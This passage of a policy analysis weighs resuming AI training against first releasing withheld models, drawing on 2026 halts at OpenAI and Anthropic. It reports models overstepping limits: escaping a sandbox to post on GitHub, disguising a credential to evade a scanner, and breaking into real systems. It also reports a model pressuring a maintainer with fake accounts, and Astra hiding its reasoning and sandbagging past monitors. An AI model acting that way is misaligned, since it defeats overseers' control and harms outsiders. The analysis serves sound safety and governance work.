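| What stopped | Research use of models with code or internet tools; reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest run | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models; higher-risk training environments | Pretraining of the next model |
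| What continued | Other research; products; later, smaller training runs | Products | Other training; existing products | Work outside pretraining, with fewer staff on capabilities; products |
| What came back first | A restricted way to run code | Training and internal use together | Probably in-house tests, then most training environments | Nothing yet |
| Condition for restarting | New security requirements and wider monitoring | No internet access in training; repairs after break-out tests | Real-time monitoring and stronger isolation | Better security for weights and better alignment |
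| Length | Two weeks for reinforcement learning, longer for the largest run | 11 days | Several weeks for higher-risk environments | At least six weeks |
| Who decided | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |

The conditions for lifting the three halts that have ended were mostly about containment. Each company wanted to be sure that a model in training could not get out, or that someone would notice if it tried. No company waited to see how customers fared with a newly released model before resuming training. This makes sense because failures of containment had triggered the halts. A halt that began because a model was deceiving its users, or because criminals were misusing it, might need quite different evidence, and the cases of 2026 provide little guidance on that.

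In every case the company that stopped also decided when to start again. The US government showed little interest in making that decision itself. The day after OpenAI announced its September halt, Condon quoted President Trump as saying the country was not going to be "putting on brakes".

Four cases from two companies can't support general claims about how halts end. At least one of the three completed restarts led to another halt within a month. Even if none had led to another incident in that time, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such incidents would be about 63%, by the same calculation as for a release without failures.

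The halts were also short. A company can pause for 11 days or a few weeks without its investors, customers or staff losing patience, and without building up much of an overhang. Both problems would be greater in a year-long halt.

Nearly all the details come from the companies themselves. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, for example, relies on OpenAI's statement for its account of the August halt. The companies chose what to disclose and how to describe it, and there may have been other pauses they never mentioned. Their dates and lists of what stopped are probably reliable, because many employees could contradict them, but their claims that safeguards were sufficient deserve less weight.

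### Products stayed on sale

None of the four halts is known to have taken an existing product away from customers. Forlini reports that OpenAI's work on customer-facing products continued in August. Anthropic's summer pauses concerned unreleased models, and according to Rojas its pretraining delay does not affect the availability of its current models. The evidence is weakest for OpenAI's September halt. Neither Condon nor Reuters lists any product among the things that stopped, and OpenAI held its DevDay developer conference on September 29, during the halt.

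OpenAI had a safety argument for treating products differently. Tests after the Hugging Face break-in led it to conclude that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the danger came less from the models than from the conditions under which researchers ran them, and taking products offline would have done little to reduce it. OpenAI was assessing its own safeguards, though its conclusion fits the fact that all the known triggers arose in research or testing. The conclusion also concerns only what a model does by itself, and the same safeguards may not stop a determined criminal from misusing it.

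The one restriction on sales in this period came from a shortage of computing power, not from safety concerns. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on September 11 that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200 tier, because demand for Astra was using up its computing power. Existing subscribers kept their service. OpenAI had restarted its large training run two weeks earlier. It isn't clear that the same chips could have served those customers, but a company that resumes training and releases a model at nearly the same time has to divide its computing power between them. If OpenAI had released Astra but kept the large run on hold, it might have had more computing power for customers.

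Keeping old products on sale does not count as release first, but it means that under either order customers keep their access to AI, and the company keeps its income and goes on learning from the models already in use. Release first therefore adds only the benefits, evidence and risks of the newer models. These may be small if a withheld model is a minor upgrade, but Astra was a large step up in hacking ability.

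Anthropic's pretraining delay comes closer to releasing withheld models first than anything OpenAI did. As announced, it doesn't stop the company from releasing models it has already trained, so customers could be trying a new model before the next pretraining run begins. But the delay is only a partial limit on training, because Anthropic can still strengthen its existing models through reinforcement learning.

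## What happened when withheld models were released

No company is known to have released a withheld model while a full training limit was in force. The closest cases are models released after a period of withholding. In most of these, the company kept training stronger models throughout, so none isolates the effect of releasing under a training limit. They can still show what outsiders found that the company's own tests had missed, and how the company responded.

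### GPT-2 in 2019

The practice began in February 2019 with a much weaker model, GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). OpenAI announced it but held back the full version for fear that people would mass-produce fake news and spam with it. It published a version with 124 million parameters immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Between stages, OpenAI and outside research groups studied how people might misuse the text and whether software could detect it.

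OpenAI reported in November that readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than the previous version's. It also reported that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, and that a detector caught about 95% of the model's text. The company had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Each stage of GPT-2's release was a fairly good guide to the next, since the versions differed mainly in size. But OpenAI was publishing the weights, so it could not have taken a version back if its release had gone badly. By August 2019, outside researchers had published a replica of the full model, and withholding the original then protected very little. OpenAI kept training, and in 2020 it announced GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters.

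### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 so that the people who maintain important software could fix flaws in that software before attackers had a model equally good at finding them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use.

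Anthropic never planned to sell Mythos Preview to the general public. It hoped to release later models of the same class once it had good enough safeguards, and intended to try those safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model. Using the public release of a weaker model to prepare for a stronger one is much of what supporters of releasing first want, though Anthropic did it without stopping training.

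An update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported the first results on May 22. The partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. A bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

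Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects is better evidence of how reliable the findings were. The model estimated that 6,202 of the flaws it found were high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

The most useful discovery was about the software industry's ability to keep up with fixing flaws. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The company said that the usual 90-day period for fixing flaws had barely begun and that its count probably missed some patches, but it acknowledged that it was adding to an overloaded system. A laboratory test that counts the flaws a model finds can't measure how quickly hundreds of volunteers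 will fix them.

This backlog was also a drawback of the programme. Besides the 455 reported flaws without a known patch, Anthropic had 827 confirmed flaws it had not yet reported. A list of these flaws would be very valuable to a thief. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing the details. Normal disclosure rules explain some of the secrecy, since describing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, but they also left outsiders unable to check most of the results at the time.

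### How large the leap was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence in June. It distinguishes finding a flaw from developing an exploit, which is a way to use the flaw in an attack. Press coverage often treated these two skills as one.

The evidence of a leap is strong for exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two models were level in some earlier comparisons, partly because those used an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. A regulator clearing a withheld model for release would need to check that the tests were run on the version being released.

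The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But the organisations also had a huge new budget for finding them, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, which had been heavily audited and already scanned by other AI tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

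The curl result shows what outside use can add. Anthropic chose its most impressive finds for the launch, as any company would, and a user with no stake in the product reported a case where the model did little. But the result came from a restricted programme, so a company doesn't need a general release to get this kind of correction.

Epoch AI still thought that wide access to these skills would require much faster patching to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. That supports Anthropic's decision to give defenders a head start, but the head start was short. On June 2 Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. On June 26 OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the model was competitive with Mythos Preview on one exploit benchmark while producing about a third as much output. Sol went on general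 sale on July 9, three months after Glasswing began. A company that withholds a model can't count on its rivals to wait, although one benchmark doesn't prove that the two models were equal, and Sol had its own safeguards.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing on June 2. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that the company had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for general access and that, as far as it knew, neither had any other developer. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and called the safeguards robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had gone from judging such a model too disruptive for all but a few organisations to selling a public version.

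The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the work was nearly finished on June 2. That is possible, since Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on it in the month before launch, and outside testers had spent many hours attacking the safeguards. A public bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours had produced no universal jailbreak (a prompt that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour), though the UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one in a short test. But Anthropic hadn't published a standard in advance that others could use to judge when the safeguards were good enough.

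Fable 5 was also not the model Anthropic had withheld. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which is modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks and costs less than half as much to use. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to Glasswing partners, without the cybersecurity safeguards, and released Fable 5 to everyone with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests. The classifiers send any request that looks like hacking, most biology and chemistry questions, and suspected distillation attempts to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic made them overcautious so that it could release the model sooner, and reported that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

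This arrangement gave customers most of the benefit early. The payments company Stripe reported that in early testing, Fable 5 made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, work that would have taken a team more than two months. The arrangement also limits what the company can learn from the release. Millions of sessions can show how well the classifiers work and how the model handles ordinary tasks, but they can show very little about what the public would do with the hacking skills of Mythos 5, because the classifiers are meant to block sessions that use those skills.

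### The order of June 12

On June 12, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the country, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

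The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it partly restricted internal use, even though the government was reacting to a product on sale.

Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Testers had already attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before the release, so this may be the kind of warning that a release is supposed to produce. But Amazon was also a Glasswing partner, and Anthropic's account leaves open whether the Amazon researchers needed the public release to find the technique.

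Anthropic thought the warning was mostly a false alarm. In its tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially stop all new frontier releases. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but its comparison with weaker models is a fair test of whether the bypass gave attackers anything new.

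The company then trained another classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless coding. On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the controls had been relaxed. Fortune (2026) reported that he described the two weeks of joint work as ensuring that Fable was in "alignment" with US interests. That is a vague condition for ending a hold, and by Anthropic's account the original letter gave no details of the security concern.

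The episode shows that a company can withdraw a hosted model from all its users within hours. The expected-loss test in the worked model assumes every warning is correct, so it leaves out the harm of a false alarm, which takes a useful model away from its users. Some of the users in this episode were defending important software. The complaint was about Fable 5's safeguards, but the order also took away Mythos 5, which defenders were meant to use with fewer safeguards. Camille Stewart Gloster, who runs a cybersecurity advisory firm, said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* that the halt would cut short an early window for experiments.

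A shared scale for jailbreaks might prevent some of these disputes. Anthropic has started to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four things:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily other people could find it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first. The government might have disputed that score, but it would at least have had a specific claim to dispute.

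### Holds by request

The government has also delayed wider access without ordering it. In late April the White House opposed a plan to extend Mythos Preview to 120 companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The White House was reportedly worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power. An Anthropic spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that computing power was "not a constraint". The larger expansion came about a month later, on June 2, after what Anthropic described as close collaboration with the government and others.

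Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to limit the model to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported the request as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI began the limited preview on June 26 and objected in the same announcement that the practice kept good tools from users and cyber defenders. It released the model generally 13 days later, after the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested it.

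Accounts differ on whether this counts as government permission. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official replied that no permission was required or granted, and that an executive order of June 2 ruled out mandatory licensing. The order called for a voluntary system in which companies give the government early access for up to 30 days. The official may well be right about the law. But OpenAI agreed to its preview two weeks after another government letter had taken its main competitor's best models offline, so it had good reason to treat a request as more than a suggestion.

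OpenAI wanted the preview to show whether the safeguards stopped misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their work. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Altman did not list the changes there, so it's hard to judge how much the 13 days achieved.

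Neither the preview nor the government's tests are known to have revealed the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, the most important problem that summer. Customers probably would not have seen it either, because they used Sol with production safeguards. Selling a protected version of a model for a year might reveal nothing about what the unprotected version does in a research cluster. This seriously limits the evidence from releasing first if the next step is to resume training, because the unprotected version is the one that runs during training.

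### Astra, from August 7 to September 3

OpenAI held back Astra on its own initiative after announcing on August 7 that the model might receive a Critical rating in cybersecurity. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the delay, according to an official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

By September 1, further tests had settled the question. Astra had built a chain of exploits that escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In another test, meant to use known flaws, it also found and used two unknown ones, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers. OpenAI got this benefit from testing before any customer had the model.

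Before release, OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misuse by criminals and against harmful actions the model takes by itself. In a set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests and Sol refused 59%, so Astra failed about a fifth as often. Classifiers and account checks gave further protection against misuse. To guard against harmful actions by the model itself, OpenAI extended its internal monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools. The monitor can stop a task that looks unauthorised.

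Access to Astra came in levels:

- A small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.
- Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work, was to follow.
- Paying customers and developers would get the model with its full safeguards.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on September 3 and promised paying customers access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). By September 8 Amazon's cloud customers could use it too, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). The broad release came about a month after the first warning. OpenAI still limited ordinary chat use to 50 messages a week for subscribers paying $100 a month and 200 for those paying $200, according to Notebookcheck.

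OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, which should have made the decision more difficult. Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade detection, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI notes that it had told the model to hide in most of these tests, and that Astra otherwise breaks fewer rules than Sol.

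This makes a release less useful as evidence, because monitors are less likely to catch a flaw in a model that can conceal its reasoning. Better alignment could more than make up for this, but then the case for release depends on OpenAI's alignment tests being accurate.

OpenAI tested Astra on difficult requests that customers had made of earlier models, and on jailbreaks that people had found in previous rounds of testing. But the failures that most clearly changed its training happened inside the company. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI strengthened its alignment training and set stricter thresholds, and it now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use begins.

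### What a training limit would have changed

Anthropic could not have released Fable 5 under a strict training limit if it had trained the underlying model after the limit began, because that model is somewhat stronger than Mythos Preview. Anthropic would have had to add the classifiers to Mythos Preview instead. This seems feasible, since the classifiers are separate systems and training them doesn't make the main model more capable. But Mythos Preview costs two and a half times as much to use, so fewer people would probably have bought it, and the release would have produced less benefit and less evidence.

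Astra would have been a harder case because some of its protection comes from refusals that OpenAI trained into the model, and a cap on total computation would have restricted that training. Of these cases, Astra comes closest to releasing a withheld model before resuming training, because of the August hold on OpenAI's largest training run. However, the hold ended before the release began.

Continued training also affected how the companies could use what they learned. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it already expected more capable models within months. The Amazon report led to a new classifier in about two weeks, but changing a model's underlying behavior takes longer, and by then the next model may be far along in development. Anthropic has also promised not to train new Claude models on the customer data it keeps for 30 days to detect misuse of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This protects customers'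 privacy, but it means that lessons from those records reach later models mainly through the company's safeguards and staff.

The longest-lasting change came in October, when Anthropic replaced Glasswing, a one-off arrangement, with a permanent programme in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access. The programme covers Anthropic's most capable current models and future ones. A company emerging from a halt could use such a programme to release a withheld model to defenders first. It would still need to decide how long to wait before starting the next training run, and no release so far has included a wait long enough to show whether waiting helps.

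## What is known about internal use while release is held

The argument for resuming training first depends on the withheld model being contained. If no customer can use the model, it can't help a criminal, so the company can study it in relative safety. But staff may be using it every day, and engineers have to let it act to train and test it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through outside use.

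### How an unreleased model can still do harm

The most worrying possibility is that the model helps to build its successor. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the informal blog AI Futures Notes, which is linked to the AI Futures Project, describes a scenario in which a company uses an unreleased model for AI research. The model helps to build a more capable one and influences its goals. If the older model is misaligned, the new one probably is too, and it may be good enough at deception to pass its safety tests. By then, competition will also be pushing the company to release it. A check before release therefore comes after the most important step, when the older model influenced the new one's goals.

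This argument is strongest when AI does nearly all the research. As long as people choose the ideas and check the results, a misaligned model has far fewer chances to shape its successor unnoticed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that people still set the company's research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. But OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that AI systems that can build their own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control.

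AI Futures Notes tentatively concludes that nobody should delay public release without also slowing development and internal use. This is a direct objection to resuming training first while allowing internal use. The post acknowledges that release has drawbacks too, plausibly the largest being that rivals can use a released model for their own AI research.

A model can also damage the systems it works on. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models that broke into Hugging Face also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Apollo Research describes a scenario, much worse than any known incident, in which a model secretly pursuing its own goals changes its training process and hides copies of itself on the company's computers.

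The risk of theft, as METR pointed out, exists even if nobody inside the company uses the model.

An unreleased model gives its owner an advantage that outsiders can't see. Apollo Research worries that a company whose AI rapidly improved itself in private could gain unprecedented economic and political power. An OpenAI team member, quoted in a forum post on *Research acceleration*, warned that by default only a few laboratories will see such self-improvement.

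Release narrows this gap but may not close it. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, another forum post, says that Anthropic weakened Fable 5's machine-learning abilities to keep competitors from using it to speed up their own research. The company switched to milder methods after a controversy. Its own researchers presumably had a version without these limits.

A ban on internal use would mostly stop a new model from helping to build the next one. It would do less to protect the company's systems, because models also act during training and testing, and it would do nothing about theft.

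### How much AI speeds up AI research

How much such a ban matters depends on how much AI contributes to research. OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. In October, its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that the share rose from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

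OpenAI explained its basic method in September. An AI classifier judges whether an agent did what a researcher asked, and OpenAI measures the task's difficulty by the estimated time a person would need. The September analysis left out sessions with uncertain outcomes, which could make the agents look better if failures are harder to confirm than successes. OpenAI's November follow-up used an updated method.

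OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign, so the doubling doesn't show that the agents became twice as capable. The figures overstate the improvement if researchers learned to hand over the work that agents do well, and understate it if they began assigning harder tasks. Success also varies by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

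Even a high success rate can have a limited effect on the pace of research. If agents could do 46% of all research work instantly and people had to do the rest at their usual speed, research would take 54% as long, making it at most 1.85 times as fast. The agents' real share is probably lower, because researchers don't give every task to an agent. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents produced, and people had to intervene at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully in roughly the first half of the year.

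In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate.

The two reports are compatible, because OpenAI counted completed tasks while Google DeepMind looked at how quickly its models improved. Agents can finish many more tasks without making the models improve much faster if computing power or good ideas are scarce. But Google DeepMind's position has since become less clear. In late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International.

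Anthropic's figures point to a larger effect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with Anthropic's public statement in August that the speed-up was significant but below a factor of two. The version that METR read in private gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

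A survey of OpenAI's researchers gives another rough estimate of how much coding agents speed up progress. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep frontier coding agents. By Greenblatt's formula for software progress, losing 30% of computing power would slow progress to 0.7^0.45, or 85% of its former pace, so the agents would speed it up by a factor of about 1.17. The same calculation for staff gives 0.6^0.55, or 76%, and a factor of about 1.32. The survey question was hypothetical. The staff figure is also probably too high, because the formula counts agents' work as labour too.

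| Source of estimate | What it covers | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| METR, October | Anthropic's progress compared with its historical rate | About 2 times |
| Anthropic staff, informally | Effect of Mythos on Anthropic's research | About 4 times |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Effect of Mythos on Anthropic's research | 1.55 times |
| OpenAI survey and Greenblatt's formula | Value of coding agents to the median researcher | About 1.2 to 1.3 times |
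| Google DeepMind, October | Its own AI progress | Not significant |

These numbers measure different things. METR's figure includes the effect of extra computing power, for example, and individual researchers often overlook bottlenecks elsewhere when they estimate how much faster AI makes them. Still, it would be surprising if AI had no effect on the pace of research at Anthropic or OpenAI.

The choice between the two orders depends mainly on how much an unreleased model adds to the best one already on sale, and there is very little evidence on this. The forum post on Fable 5 suggests that Anthropic could have used Opus 4.8 in place of Mythos, so the difference may have been modest. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, noticed that OpenAI's spending on agents jumped from about $160 per researcher per day in July to about $600 by late August. His best guess was that staff had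 gained access to the model later released as Astra. That fits the start of the jump, but spending kept rising after OpenAI restricted internal work with Astra on August 7, so the increase probably had other causes as well.

METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the June release and judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. But the tasks were too easy to show the full extent of its abilities, so METR's judgement relied partly on trends and on information from Anthropic.

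*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a study on the site Normal Tech, likewise found that frontier agents struggle with open-ended research. The study describes its findings as tentative and discloses that its authors are known for a particular position in the debate on self-improvement. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities were also getting harder to measure. A rule that allowed internal use until a model could automate research would therefore depend on a measurement that is becoming less reliable.

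### What OpenAI learned from a long-running model

The best example of internal use producing safety evidence before release is OpenAI's experience with a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when some staff started using the model under monitoring, it behaved in ways that the company's usual tests before deployment had missed.

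In one case, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a significantly better way to adjust the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model being trained. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but under the contest's rules, entries are submitted on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the isolated environment it ran in) and then submitted its result on GitHub.

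OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Later record entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7 during an outside evaluation. So an unreleased OpenAI model had helped a competitor's model with a piece of AI research, and OpenAI could not undo this. This did no harm, but a leaked method for something more important would have been just as hard to recall.

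In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised an access credential so that the scanner would not recognise it, and wrote in its comments and reasoning that this was the purpose. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so approving actions one at a time was a poor safeguard for a model that worked for days.

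OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that the model was worse at remembering its instructions during long sessions and trained it to remember them better. It also added a monitor that watches the whole session and can pause it for the user to inspect. OpenAI then replayed some situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model tried to shut down every process it could on the machine it was using, but the command timed out.

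This supports internal use before release, since a small group of users found the failures while the company could still stop everything quickly. In the expected-loss test, it means a fairly high chance of a warning for a fairly small loss. But it isn't a strong argument for resuming training first, because staff could also use a withheld model internally while a training limit remained in force.

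The case also shows that good results from one kind of internal use can be a poor guide to another. In its account, published on July 20, OpenAI wrote that it had observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards since it began restoring access several weeks earlier. On the same day, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service that ran code for training. The break-in doesn't contradict the account, because it happened during cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards.

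### Tests that reached real systems

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explains that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Axios reported that the models were deliberately run without their normal cybersecurity safeguards.

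Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, although a model that believes it is in a simulation has some excuse for attacking what it finds there. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, investigated a separate incident that occurred during its own test of Mythos 5 in July. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off its cybersecurity safeguards. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

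The institute then replayed the scenario to find out why the model had done this. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce how often it attacked, so confusion about the simulation is a weak explanation for that incident. When researchers asked it separately, the model often replied that such an attack would be harmful, which means a company can't learn what a model will do simply by asking it.

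Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The result doesn't show whether they are better behaved or better at recognising tests.

These tests revealed serious problems that ordinary customers might never have seen, because customers use the models with safeguards. But the tests also exposed outsiders to harm, because a capable model was running without safeguards while it could reach the internet. The same danger could arise with a model that nobody outside the company can buy, although withholding a model from sale was not the issue here, since Anthropic had already released Mythos 5 to selected partners by July.

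Safety testing continues whether models are released first or training resumes first, so a model could escape its testing environment under either order. Resuming training first increases this risk if each new model is better at escaping. Such escapes may also be more common than the best-known cases suggest. In November, EconoTimes reported that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had allegedly escaped testing environments.

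### METR's doubts about Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August risk report covers the risk from its models as of July 15, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, Model 2, which Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. Its argument relies partly on experience with earlier Anthropic models. That experience is reasonable evidence as long as new models resemble the old ones, but the report lists the possibility that relevant abilities or tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

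Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

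If the risk from internal use is low because the models have limited abilities, it should stay roughly as low while a training limit holds and only existing models are in use. Once training resumes, that reason for low risk would gradually disappear as models become more capable. Anthropic would then need much better evidence of alignment or much stronger safeguards to keep the same risk rating.

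METR's reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. METR had much wider access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

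METR's wider access did not give the public much more to check. In its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR said the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. That may well be true, and it makes the problem difficult, because better evidence about what an internal model contributes to research is also more useful to competitors.

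Redaction was much less of a problem in an earlier pilot. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions.

Anthropic has since begun giving METR still better access. Under an arrangement announced on October 15, six METR staff get nearly the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, according to a Japanese news report (Akinai, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. This is close to the kind of outside auditing that would make resuming training first easier to defend.

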